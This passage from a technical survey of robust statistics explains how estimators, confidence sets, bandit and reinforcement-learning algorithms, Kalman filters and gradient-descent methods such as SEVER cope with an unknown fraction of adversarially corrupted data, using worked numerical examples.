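In one dimension, the median can be computed without knowing ε. In high dimensions, a statistician could run an algorithm with a cautious upper bound on ε, but its error guarantee then depends on that upper bound rather than on the actual fraction. In the running example (d = 10,000, n = 4,000,000 and ε = 0.05), running the iteratively reweighted mean with ε set to 0.25 instead of 0.05 makes its error bound about 25 times as large.

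Dalalyan and Minasyan avoid this with Lepski's method, a general technique for choosing among estimates when the right setting is unknown:

1. List candidate fractions by repeatedly multiplying the estimator's limit of 0.28 by a constant factor below 1. With a factor of one half, the running example needs only four: 0.138, 0.069, 0.035 and 0.017.
2. Compute the iteratively reweighted mean for each candidate, and draw a ball around it whose radius is the error bound for that candidate.
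3. Starting with the largest candidate, add the balls one at a time for as long as they all have a point in common.
4. Return the centre of the last ball added.

If the unspecified constant in the error bound is 1, the four radii are 0.64, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.10. The true fraction is 0.05, so the first two candidates are valid upper bounds, and with high probability both of their balls contain the true mean. These two balls therefore overlap, and the method reaches at least the second. It may move on to a smaller ball only if that ball overlaps the second. The centre it returns is therefore within 0.27 + 0.27 of the second ball's centre, which is within 0.27 of the true mean. The total error is at most three times the second radius, or about 0.80, compared with a bound of 0.20 when ε is known.

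Not knowing the fraction therefore increases the error bound by a constant factor, which is 3 from the overlapping balls and a little more because the candidates are spaced out. A finer list of candidates reduces this extra amount but takes more computation. The bounds for all the candidates must hold at once, but this adds only the logarithm of the number of candidates to d. The main practical obstacle is that the method requires numerical values for the radii, and the theorem for sub-Gaussian data doesn't give a value for the constant.

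*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a method for converting any robust estimator that needs a tight upper bound on ε into one that doesn't, with essentially the same accuracy.

A wrong value for the corrupted fraction barely affects some algorithms. Anderson and Phillips corrupted 20 percent of their data and gave the algorithms values from 1 to 46 percent. Most of the estimators had nearly the same error across that range. The filter based on Dong, Hopkins and Li's many-direction score, for example, removes fewer points per round when the stated fraction is low, but runs for more rounds until the data pass its test. The exception was a gradient method, which did worse when the stated fraction was too low.

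### Stating the error without ε

Lepski's method returns an estimate whose error is at most three times a radius that depends on the corrupted fraction ε. The statistician can't compute this bound when ε is unknown. The radius of the last ball can't replace it, because balls for candidate values smaller than ε may overlap the others and still miss the true mean.

A confidence set is a region, computed from the data, that contains the true mean with a stated probability such as 95 percent. Its diameter is the largest distance between two of its points. If ε is known, a ball around a good estimate can be used as a confidence set, with diameter of order √(d/n) + ε. Luo and Gao (2024) worked out the one-dimensional case with unknown ε in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) extended the result to d dimensions in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High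 Dimensions*.

Their setting is Huber contamination of a Gaussian with identity covariance. The statistician knows that ε is at most 0.05 but not what it is, and the set must be valid for every ε up to that ceiling and every distribution of outliers. For a fixed failure probability, the smallest diameter that any method can achieve is then of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

The second term vanishes on perfectly clean data, but the first remains. Ignoring constants, the table compares the first term with the diameter for a statistician who knows that the data are clean.

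| Samples per dimension, n/d | Known to be clean | Clean, but ε unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 10¹² | 0.000001 | 0.19 |

With a million samples per dimension (n/d = 10⁶), halving the diameter would require increasing n/d to 10²⁴, because log(n/d) has to quadruple.

 

These figures show how slowly the diameter shrinks, not its actual size, because the formula treats the ceiling of 0.05 as a constant and drops it. For one dimension, Luo and Gao also give a rate that keeps the ceiling, written ε_max:

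1/√n + ε_max/√log(nε_max² + e) + ε_max/√log(ε_max/ε + e),

where e is 2.718. For a million clean samples and a ceiling of 0.05, this comes to 0.019. That is still 19 times the 0.001 for data known to be clean, but less than the 0.051 for a statistician who simply assumes the worst. The advantage disappears quickly if there is some contamination. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives 0.054, no better than assuming 0.05 from the start.

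### Why clean data can pass for contaminated data

Suppose the data are a million clean draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Could the true mean be 0.01 instead, with an adversary supplying 5 percent of the samples? To produce the same data, the outliers would need the density

q(x) = 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − 0.01),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. This works as long as q is not negative, which is true for every x below 5.13. Only about one clean sample in seven million lies beyond that point, so a slightly adjusted q gives data that nobody could tell from clean data with a million samples.

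By symmetry, the true mean could also be −0.01. A valid interval has to allow for both, so it must be at least 0.02 long in most samples. The classical 95 percent interval for clean data is 0.004 long.

A larger shift is easier to rule out. For a mean of r, q becomes negative beyond about 0.05/r, so at r = 0.1 the imitation fails at 0.56, where there are many samples. The statistician can rule out r only if some samples lie beyond about 0.05/r. The largest of n Gaussian samples is about √(2 log n) from the mean, so the interval shrinks slowly as n grows.

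The median of these data is close to 0 in either case. Its error is tiny if the data are clean and 0.01 if they are contaminated, which is well within what 5 percent contamination allows. The estimate is as good as it can be in both situations, but the statistician doesn't know which of the two error bounds applies.

### The smallest valid set

Luo and Gao's interval relies on the tails, where the two explanations differ. Its lower limit is based on the point below which 0.27 percent of the data lie. In a clean Gaussian sample, this point is 2.78 below the mean, so adding 3 to it gives a rough estimate of the mean. An adversary can move the point down arbitrarily far by adding very low values, but can't move it up much, because at least 95 percent of the samples are clean and include low values of their own. Luo and Gao prove that the estimate is at most 2/3 too high for any ε up to 0.05,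 so subtracting 2/3 gives a valid lower limit for the mean.

The same holds for any t from 1.6 up to a maximum that grows with n. To get a lower limit, the statistician takes the quantile of the data at twice the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t, then adds t and subtracts 2/t. A large t gives a tighter limit, but only if ε is smaller than that tail probability. The method computes the limits for all t and keeps the highest, so low contamination can tighten the result even when ε is unknown. For the upper limit, the method uses the matching high quantiles, subtracts t, adds 2/t, and keeps the lowest result.

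In d dimensions, Diakonikolas and colleagues project the data onto every direction and compute the lower limit in each. The confidence set consists of all points that satisfy every limit. Its diameter has the optimal order, but computing the set takes time exponential in d because there are so many directions.

These sets can be long in practice even though their length has the optimal order. On a million clean samples, Luo and Gao's explicit interval has a length of about 0.90. The median with a fixed allowance for 5 percent contamination gives an interval of length 0.26, using the constants in their paper. The explicit interval is the shorter of the two only with more than 10⁴⁰ samples. A different construction in their appendix attains the rate that keeps the ceiling.

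### What an efficient algorithm can achieve

Estimating the mean under Huber contamination takes only polynomial time, whether or not ε is known. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that computing a small confidence set is much harder if ε is unknown. They prove that a statistical query algorithm can achieve a diameter of order m^(−1/2) only with exponentially many queries or with averages so precise that estimating them takes about d^Ω(m) samples. (The Ω means that the exponent is at least a constant times m.)

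The proof uses the imitation from the previous example along a single unknown direction. The data are exactly Gaussian in all other directions, and the outliers are chosen so that the first m moments along the unknown direction match those of a clean Gaussian. This is possible as long as the true mean is within about 1/√m of that Gaussian's mean. As in the earlier lower bound for efficient estimators, an algorithm that doesn't know the direction has to examine roughly d^m averages.

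For d = 100 and ignoring constants, a diameter of 0.5 corresponds to m = 4 and 10⁸ samples, and a diameter of 0.25 to m = 16 and 10³² samples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this trade-off, using about d^m samples:

1. Compute a preliminary estimate of the mean from a separate part of the data, with any efficient robust estimator that is reasonably accurate.
2. For each of a list of candidate fractions, look for weights on the remaining samples under which their moments agree with those of a Gaussian centred at the preliminary estimate. The weights obey the usual cap, with the candidate fraction in place of ε. Smaller candidates have to match more moments.
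3. Find the smallest candidate for which such weights exist, and return a ball around the preliminary estimate. The smaller the candidate, the smaller the ball.

Step 2 is a linear program, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in its size. The algorithm matches moments instead of the whole Gaussian shape because even a tiny error in the preliminary estimate would make matching the whole shape impossible. But if the preliminary estimate is far off, discarding a small fraction of the data can't make the moments agree, so the ball is large.

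The diameter has the optimal order plus an extra term of order m^(−1/2). The lower bound shows that statistical query algorithms of this complexity can't avoid this term. The result establishes how the extra term scales with m but doesn't give a usable procedure. With the paper's constants, the radius is at least 22/√m, so a radius below 1 requires m above 484.

### Cases where the interval never shrinks

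The Gaussian result depends on light tails. For Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|), shifting the mean by r changes the density by a factor of at most e^r. If r is 0.05, this factor is less than 1/0.95, so an adversary who controls 5 percent of the samples can make the data look exactly like clean data with a mean shifted by 0.05. Even infinitely many clean samples therefore can't rule out a shift of that size. But for noise uniform on an interval, Luo and Gao obtain a confidence interval with length of order 1/n + ε without knowing ε.

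The variance must also be known exactly. Suppose the statistician allows for a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 1. The narrower Gaussian has thinner tails, so even if its mean is shifted by 0.04, corruption can make its data match clean data everywhere, including in the tails. No number of clean samples can then rule out the shift. If ε is known, not knowing the variance increases the error by only a constant factor.

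The advantage also disappears if the adversary can delete data as well as add it. Gaussians with means 0 and 0.125 are within total variation distance 0.05 of each other, so clean data from one could also be corrupted data from the other. The shrinking intervals therefore don't carry over to strong contamination, the model that most efficient estimators are designed for.

The loss from not knowing ε also varies between other kinds of data. In *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) determined this loss for contaminated yes-or-no data. They also studied a random network in which some nodes are corrupt. In this setting, the best estimation error has the same order as for yes-or-no data, but they proved that no confidence interval can adapt to an unknown ε.

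### What this means for confidence widths

In the linear bandit algorithm of Mitra and colleagues, the confidence width is proportional to 1 + α√M, where α is the fraction of corrupted agents and M is the number of agents. If all 40,000 agents in a team are honest but the server has only the bound α ≤ 0.05, the width is 11 times what the team needs.

The one-dimensional theory indicates how much a better server could narrow its intervals. Honest predictions for an arm are Gaussian, and adversarial agents can't remove them, so the problem resembles Huber contamination with M samples. With a ceiling of 0.05 on the corrupted fraction, the rate for a clean sample of 40,000 is 0.028, compared with 0.055 if the server assumes the fraction is at the ceiling and 0.005 if the fraction is known to be zero. Up to constants, the narrowest valid interval is therefore about half as wide as the cautious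 one. With only 400 agents, not knowing the fraction matters little because the sampling error is as large as the ceiling.

A smaller upper bound on α, the corrupted fraction, helps more than a better algorithm, but finding one requires information beyond the data, because outliers may be indistinguishable from inliers. For example, if an audit of 300 randomly chosen agents finds no liars, α is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

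The lower bounds on confidence sets imply higher regret only for algorithms that never drop an arm without a valid confidence width. Such an algorithm keeps playing poor arms until the cautious width falls below their gaps. But low regret does not require valid confidence sets, because regret depends only on which arms the learner plays. For example, a learner that drops the best arm loses little if a nearly equal arm remains.

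### Bandits with an unknown corruption budget

Bogunovic and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to adapt their phased elimination algorithm to an unknown corruption budget C. They replaced C in the algorithm's width with a guess. The guess starts at order √T, up to factors in d and log T, which is small enough that the extra width adds only about √T to the regret. Later in the run, the guess halves with each phase.

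The guess may eventually fall below the true C, and the width is then no longer valid. Ignoring factors that depend on d, this happens only once phases last about T/C rounds. In a phase that long, the whole budget can shift an arm's average by only about C²/T. The algorithm may drop the best arm, but only if the best remaining arm is within about C²/T of it, so the loss over T rounds is of order C².

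When the corruption budget C is unknown, the regret bound is the one for known C plus a term of order C². With a million rounds and C = 100, the extra term is about 10,000. At C = 1,000 it is about a million, as large as the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. If C is known, regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds T whenever C does.

Bogunovic and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can't avoid this penalty if it does well on clean data. Suppose arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 and arm 2 has a mean reward of 0, and the algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 1,000 without corruption. It then plays arm 2 at most 2,000 times. If arm 2's mean reward is 1 instead, the adversary can subtract 1 from the reward each time the algorithm plays it. The observations then look the same as before, so the algorithm still plays arm 2 at most 2,000 times. With a budget of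 2,000, the adversary causes a regret of about 499,000 over a million rounds. An algorithm that explores more on clean data would be harder to mislead this way, but would have higher regret without corruption.

These results are of little use against an adversary who corrupts a constant fraction of the rounds, because the corruption budget required grows in proportion to T and soon far exceeds √T.

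The penalty also depends on the adversary seeing which arm the learner has chosen. Earlier work had achieved regret that grows only in proportion to C, even with C unknown, when the arms are unrelated and the adversary can't see the choice. Bogunovic and colleagues found another exception in contextual problems where the options vary enough from round to round. A greedy algorithm, which always plays the arm that currently looks best, then learns about every direction without deliberately exploring. Its regret depends nearly optimally on C, although it uses neither C nor a confidence width.

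## What changes when actions alter the state of the world?

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, an action affects the learner's later options as well as its immediate reward. The learner observes a state, such as a robot's joint positions, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Because an action may bring a reward only much later, the learner judges a policy by its value, the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every step gives a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

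Robust estimation is harder when actions alter the state than in a bandit problem. Consecutive states depend on one another, so the data are not the independent samples that the error bounds require. Errors also add up over time. If every estimated reward is 0.1 too high, the estimated value with discount factor γ = 0.9 is 1 too high. And since the current policy affects which states the learner visits, an adversary who corrupts early data can influence what the learner sees later.

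### Corrupted episodes

Policy gradient methods repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its value. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts strong contamination to this kind of learning. The learner plays K episodes. At every step, the adversary sees the state, the action, the true reward and the true next state, and may replace the reward and next state with anything. The only limit is that it may interfere in at most εK episodes.

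Under these rules, no algorithm can reliably find an optimal policy, even with infinite data. For every algorithm there is a problem in which, with probability at least 1/4, the policy it finds has a value at least ε/(2(1 − γ)) below the best possible. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this gap is 0.05, where values can reach 10. As in the lower bound for bandits, the adversary makes two different problems look the same.

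Zhang and colleagues build on an algorithm called natural policy gradient. In each iteration, it plays a batch of episodes and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression uses d known features to predict Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The algorithm then makes actions with higher predictions more likely. If the regression has a mean squared error of E, the resulting loss in value is of order

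√( AκE / (1 − γ)³ ),

where A is the number of actions. The number κ measures how well the learner's starting states cover the states that an optimal policy visits, and can be as low as 1.

If the false rewards must lie in the same range as the true ones, ordinary least squares keeps E to order ε, so the loss is of order √ε. If they can be arbitrarily large, a single one can ruin the regression. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace least squares with SEVER, a 2019 method that applies the filter to regression. SEVER fits the data, computes how strongly and in which direction each sample pulls on the fit, removes samples whose pulls are outliers, and fits again. This keeps E to order √ε, so the loss is of order ε^(1/4). Neither version requires knowing ε.

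These bounds show how the loss scales, but they guarantee little at realistic levels of corruption. With γ = 0.9, two actions, κ = 1 and rewards with variance 1, the first bound is below 10, the largest possible value, only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 episodes are corrupt, even ignoring constants. The second bound requires fewer than about 2 in a billion. Both also rely on good starting states. A variant that explores on its own has a loss of order d²·ε^(1/7), which for d = 10 is below 1 only if ε is below 10⁻¹⁴.

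The experiments were more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues added SEVER to TRPO, a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies, and tested it on six simulated robot-control tasks with 1 percent of the episodes corrupted. The adversary reversed the sign of the rewards in those episodes and multiplied them by up to 64, using whichever multiplier did the most damage to each algorithm. Plain TRPO failed on all six tasks, while the version with SEVER did about as well as it had without an attack. In a further run with a multiplier of 100, plain TRPO trained a simulated cheetah to run backwards. With that multiplier, the false rewards slightly outweigh the true ones (0.01 × 100 = 1, against 0.99).

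Large false rewards are the easiest to detect. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, SEVER caught more of the false data as the multiplier grew, and plain TRPO still worked without SEVER at multipliers up to 4. The tests did not include an adversary who shapes the false data to get past the filter. SEVER also takes a lot of computation for large networks, because the gradient for each data point has as many coordinates as the network has parameters.

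A team of agents can share the estimation of the gradient, even if some send false estimates. According to *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (2024), a team of M agents learns about M times as fast as a single agent if the number of adversaries is at most of order √M. With M^b adversaries, for b above one half, the speed-up falls to order M^(2(1−b)). In a team of 10,000, 100 adversaries have little effect on the speed-up, but 1,000 reduce it to about 100-fold. The linear bandit has the same threshold of about √M adversaries. One of the methods, a trimmed mean of each coordinate, takes only slightly more computation than a plain average. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) removes the need for a central server.

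### Q-learning with trimmed means

Q-learning estimates the values Q(s, a) of an optimal policy directly and stores them in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − β)·Q(s, a) + β·( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ).

Here β is the step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Since every update uses other entries of the table, an error in one entry spreads to the rest.

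*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) shows how easily Q-learning fails when an adversary corrupts some of the rewards. For example, if one action in a state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1, an adversary who controls 5 percent of the rewards can report −39 for the first action and 39 for the second. The average rewards become −1 and 1, so the learner prefers the wrong action. By reporting larger false rewards, the adversary can make the error in the learner's table of action values arbitrarily large.

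Their robust version changes only the reward in the update:

1. Keep all past rewards for each state-action pair.
2. Compute their trimmed mean. Half of the rewards determine an upper and a lower cut-off, and the algorithm clips the other half at these cut-offs and averages them.
3. If the result is larger than a threshold, reduce it to the threshold. The threshold shrinks as data accumulate.
4. Use the result in place of r.

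Step 3 is necessary because the trimmed mean's error bound fails with small probability, and without it a single very inaccurate estimate could introduce errors throughout the table.

In this first paper, a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair in every step. With high probability, after T steps the largest error in the table is at most of order

1/((1 − γ)^(5/2) · √T) + √ε/(1 − γ),

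up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the rewards. The first term is the error of Q-learning on clean data, and it vanishes as T grows. The second remains. It is the error of the trimmed mean, √ε, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) because the same error recurs at every future step. The square root is the price of allowing heavy-tailed rewards. If all true rewards lie in a known range, clipping every reward to that range limits the error of the average to order ε. And if the rewards have no noise at all, the median of each pair's rewards is exactly right once there are enough of them, and the corruption term disappears.

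Such a simulator is rarely available. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) let the learner follow a single trajectory and see one state-action pair at a time. Let λ be the share of time it spends on the least-visited pair. The algorithm sets its reward estimates to zero until the learner has probably visited every pair often enough. With 50 pairs, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and a million steps, this phase lasts about 137,000 steps. Because consecutive states are dependent, the algorithm uses only every τ-th sample, where τ is roughly the number of steps after which the state barely depends on the starting state. This multiplies the first term of the error bound by √τ, as in Q-learning without corruption.

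When the scale of the true rewards is unknown, the algorithm uses a threshold that grows as a power of the number of steps and so eventually exceeds any fixed scale. It still requires λ and an upper bound on ε.

The corruption term in this setting is √ε/(λ(1 − γ)). The same paper proves that an error of order √ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable even with the simulator, which leaves a gap of 1/λ. That gap looked suspicious. Under Huber contamination, chance decides which rewards are corrupt, so a rarely visited pair should have the same share of false rewards as any other. (An adversary who could choose the moment would be more dangerous. With λ = ε = 0.01, it could falsify every reward of the least-visited pair.)

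*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) closes the gap. The algorithm divides the run into epochs and leaves the table unchanged until the end of each one. It then computes a robust average for every state-action pair from all of that epoch's data and updates the whole table at once. Averaging before updating reduces the noise in each update, which removes the factor 1/λ from the corruption term.

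The adversary in this paper can also falsify the learner's record of the next state, s′. A false state affects the update through the learner's estimated value at s′, which lies in a known range with a width of order 1/(1 − γ). Clipping to this range therefore limits the error of one update to order ε/(1 − γ), and accumulation over future steps multiplies this error by another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The table compares the remaining terms, without constants, for ε = λ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and rewards of size about 1.

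| How the data arrive | What the adversary falsifies | Term that does not vanish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, all pairs in every step | Rewards | √ε/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| One pair at a time, update in every step | Rewards | √ε/(λ(1 − γ)) | 100 |
| One pair at a time, update once per epoch | Rewards | √ε/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| One pair at a time, update once per epoch | Next states | ε/(1 − γ)² | 1 |

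Since the true values are at most about 10 here, a bound of 100 guarantees nothing, while a bound of 1 is useful.

With 50 pairs and δ = 0.01, the batching theorem applies only to runs of at least about 66 million steps, divided into epochs of about 180,000. Its proof also assumes that the states are independent draws, although Maity and Mitra expect the result to extend to a single trajectory. In simulations on a grid with 4,000 pairs, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the robust version settled near the correct values. One of these tests used epochs of only 1,000 to 10,000 steps, or at most 2.5 visits per pair per epoch on average. The method may therefore need much less data than the theorem requires.

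All three algorithms compute a separate one-dimensional trimmed mean for each state-action pair. As with the medians in the linear bandit, high-dimensional estimation would not help, because only the largest single error matters. But a table with one entry per pair is feasible only if there are few states.

### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has to find a good policy from existing records, such as a hospital's past treatment decisions, and cannot try out actions itself. The adversary can inspect all the records before choosing which ones to falsify.

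Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied an adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the data. They proved that if rewards and transitions are linear in d features, a loss of order dε is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the adversary changes only rewards. To see where the factor d can come from, suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, each with its own feature and each making up 1 percent of the data. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can falsify every record of one pair and make a bad action look excellent. In ordinary prediction, this would matter only in the 1 percent of cases where the pair occurs, but a policy may choose the bad action every time it can.

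The records may also barely cover some actions. Offline algorithms usually handle this with pessimism, subtracting a margin from an action's estimated value that is larger where data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues prove that without good coverage no algorithm can adapt to an unknown ε, and their own robust algorithm requires ε to set the margin. The policy gradient methods do not need ε, but unlike offline algorithms, they can collect new data from suitable starting states.

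Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, go beyond linear models and limit the adversary to a total corruption budget C, as in the bandit literature. Their algorithm gives less weight to uncertain samples and requires C as an input. With n episodes, corruption adds a loss of order C/n, divided by a coefficient that reflects how well the data cover the problem. This loss vanishes with more data if the budget is fixed, but not if the adversary can corrupt a constant fraction of the episodes.

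The number of features, d, often exceeds the number of episodes, which makes bounds that grow with d useless. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only s of the d features matter, without knowing which ones. If the data cover at least one good policy, the loss from corruption is of order H³√(sκε), where H is the number of steps in an episode and κ again measures coverage. Earlier work had √(dκε) in place of √(sκε), so with d = 10,000 and s = 5, the new bound is about 45 times smaller.

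The usual kind of pessimism, which uses a separate margin for every state and action, does not carry over to this setting. If the algorithm doesn't know which features matter, these margins can become so large that the guarantee is meaningless. Tran and colleagues avoid them by using an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Their best bound depends on a regression that has a squared prediction error of order ε but is too slow to compute in general. The efficient alternative has a squared error of order √ε, which at ε = 0.01 is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

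### When the environment reacts to the policy

A recommendation system can change its users' tastes, so the data from last month's policy may not describe how users will respond to the next one. Performative reinforcement learning studies such problems, where deploying a policy changes the rewards and transitions. The usual goal is a stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment its deployment creates. The learner looks for it by repeatedly deploying a policy, collecting data and retraining.

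*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) adds Huber contamination to this process. At each retraining, the learner follows gradients that it has to estimate from the contaminated data. One of these gradients has an entry for every state-action pair, so estimating it is a high-dimensional mean estimation problem. Pollatos and colleagues estimate each entry separately instead of using a high-dimensional estimator. They take the entry's median over all samples, keep the 1 − ε fraction of samples closest to that median, and average those.

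The error bound for this estimator includes the usual factor for coordinatewise methods, which here is the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The simulation uses an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, so this factor is √256 = 16. Retraining still approaches a stable policy, up to an error that grows with √ε.

The estimator can also discard all the useful data about a state-action pair. Each sample concerns a single pair and is zero in all other entries, so the median of an entry is zero unless its pair makes up about half of the data. If the pair's share is below ε, the estimator discards all of its genuine non-zero values and the estimate is zero. With 256 pairs, the average share is 0.4 percent, while the simulations use corruption fractions of 1 percent and more. Retraining converged more smoothly with the robust estimator than with plain averages. However, the plots show changes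 in the policy's behaviour between rounds rather than the reward it earns, so they would not reveal that the learner had discarded useful data.

A filter treats each gradient as a single sample, and its error bound has no separate factor for the dimension. But the bound does depend on the largest variance in any direction, which is high when some pairs are rare. It is unclear whether a filter would do better here.

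### Corrupted dynamical systems

Control engineers often model a system by a state vector that changes according to

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + noise,

where A is a matrix. If A is known but the states are visible only through noisy measurements, the standard way to estimate them is the Kalman filter, which helped guide the Apollo 11 landing. (It is unrelated to the outlier filter of the earlier sections.) The Kalman filter is optimal for Gaussian noise, but a single false measurement can make its error arbitrarily large.

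Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, gave the first strong guarantee for a constant fraction of false measurements. An adversary controls each measurement with probability ε, and the method works for any ε below one half. In mean estimation, more data bring the sampling error down to zero. Here every new measurement comes with a new unknown state, so some error always remains, even on clean data. Chen and colleagues therefore compare their estimate with that of an oracle that knows which measurements are false and ignores them. With m measurements per step and d dimensions, the average excess over the oracle's error is of order

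ε log(1/ε) · ( m + d · (σ²/ν²) · log log T ),

where σ² and ν² are the variances of the noise in the motion and in the measurements. The bound leaves out a factor that depends on the system. Without corruption, the estimate is the same as the Kalman estimate with high probability. The method relies on sum-of-squares programming, so it runs in polynomial time but is probably too slow for most control systems. If the influence of past states fades quickly, a simple variant that truncates the Kalman filter also works.

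The guarantee requires the false measurements to occur at random times. If the adversary can choose the times, strong impossibility results apply. For example, it could falsify a long run of consecutive measurements so that they trace a plausible but wrong path. With random times and ε = 0.05, the probability that five given consecutive measurements are all false is about 3 in 10 million.

If A is unknown, the learner has to estimate it from the observed states. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, study this problem for a single trajectory of T steps in which an ε share of the recorded states is false. A false state spoils two equations, the one that leads to it and the one that starts from it. Their main estimator first discards states with extremely large entries. It then gives every remaining equation its own correction vector and fits A and the corrections together, with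 a penalty that keeps most of the corrections at zero. If A has k non-zero entries, the sum of the squared errors in its entries is of order

k/T + dε,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term vanishes with more data. The second is 1 for d = 50 and ε = 0.02, and it is probably larger than necessary, since for independent data the best possible error grows with ε² instead of ε. The adversary has to choose which times to corrupt without seeing the data, and the system must be stable, so that the effect of past noise dies out.

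In simulations with d = 50, k = 150 and up to 800 steps, ordinary least squares did badly when there were outliers, and most of the robust estimators did considerably better. The theorem requires more than k² = 22,500 steps, so it doesn't cover these runs. The most accurate method at ε = 0.1 alternates between guessing which records are clean and refitting A, and it has no proven guarantee.

None of these estimators is a filter of the kind used for means. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi explain that iterative filtering is difficult to extend to a single trajectory because the dependence between successive states breaks the proofs. The problem is easier with many independent trajectories, because each can count as one sample. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi report that Kanakeri and Mitra showed in 2025 how to recover A up to a small error in this setting under strong contamination, even if an ε share of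 the trajectories is entirely false.

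## What do the tools offer when models are trained on poisoned data or feedback?

Most models learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model does on each training example, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. Each step averages the gradients over many examples and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. An adversary who alters some examples controls some of the vectors in that average. Training on poisoned data is therefore a series of mean estimation problems, in which each example's gradient is a sample and the dimension d is the number of parameters.

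In linear regression, for example, the model predicts y as ⟨θ, x⟩. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at a data point (x, y) is (⟨θ, x⟩ − y)·x. The adversary can give this vector any direction and any length by choosing x and y.

### A robust average in every step

The direct approach is to replace the average gradient in each step of gradient descent with a robust estimate. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) does this with the estimator of Lai, Rao and Vempala. Let s be the distance between the current parameters and the best ones, and suppose the estimated gradient is off by at most a·s + b. In the simplest case, where the loss has curvature 1 in every direction, one full step with the exact gradient would reach the best parameters, so a step with the estimated gradient ends at most a·s + b away from them. If a is less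 than 1, the distance shrinks with repeated steps until it is about b/(1 − a). In general, a must be smaller than the lowest curvature of the loss in any direction.

For linear regression with enough data, a, b and the final error are all of order √(ε log d), and the method tolerates a corruption fraction ε of order 1/log d at most. When Prasad and colleagues raised ε too far in their simulations, the algorithm stayed at its starting point.

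If the inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, θ is the mean of y·x, so one could estimate it directly, without descent. But the variance of y·x grows with the length of θ, while the variance of the gradients falls as descent approaches the solution, so each step makes the next estimation problem easier. If θ has length 10 and the noise has variance 1, y·x has variance 201 in the direction of θ, while the gradients near the solution have variance 1. At ε = 0.05, an error of √ε standard deviations is 3.2 for y·x and 0.22 for those gradients.

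In simulations with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 samples per dimension, the method's error stayed near 0.1, while the errors of ordinary least squares and the other baselines grew with d. The outliers were easy to find because their inputs were about d times as far from the centre as the clean ones. A less artificial test used photographs of faces with parts covered up. The method's reconstruction had a root-mean-square error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares, 0.13 for the best competitor and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

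*On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) still uses this approach, combining the same gradient estimator with faster descent methods. But the reduction to mean estimation doesn't always give the best possible error, as *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) notes for regression.

### Sever

Estimating every gradient robustly is slow, and in *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) also found that few rounds of filtering removed any points. Their method therefore filters only after the model has finished training. It removes the examples whose gradients at the final parameters lie far out along the direction of greatest variance, trains the model again, and repeats until the filter removes nothing. Zhang and colleagues later used this method for policy gradients.

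This works because a small fraction of outliers can keep a model at the wrong parameters only if their gradients are large. Suppose that 5 percent of the examples are outliers, and that the clean gradients at the final parameters average 1 in some direction. Training stops only when the average of all the gradients is zero, so the outliers' gradients must average −19 in that direction. The variance of all the gradients in that direction is then at least 19, which the filter can detect if the variance of the clean gradients is much smaller.

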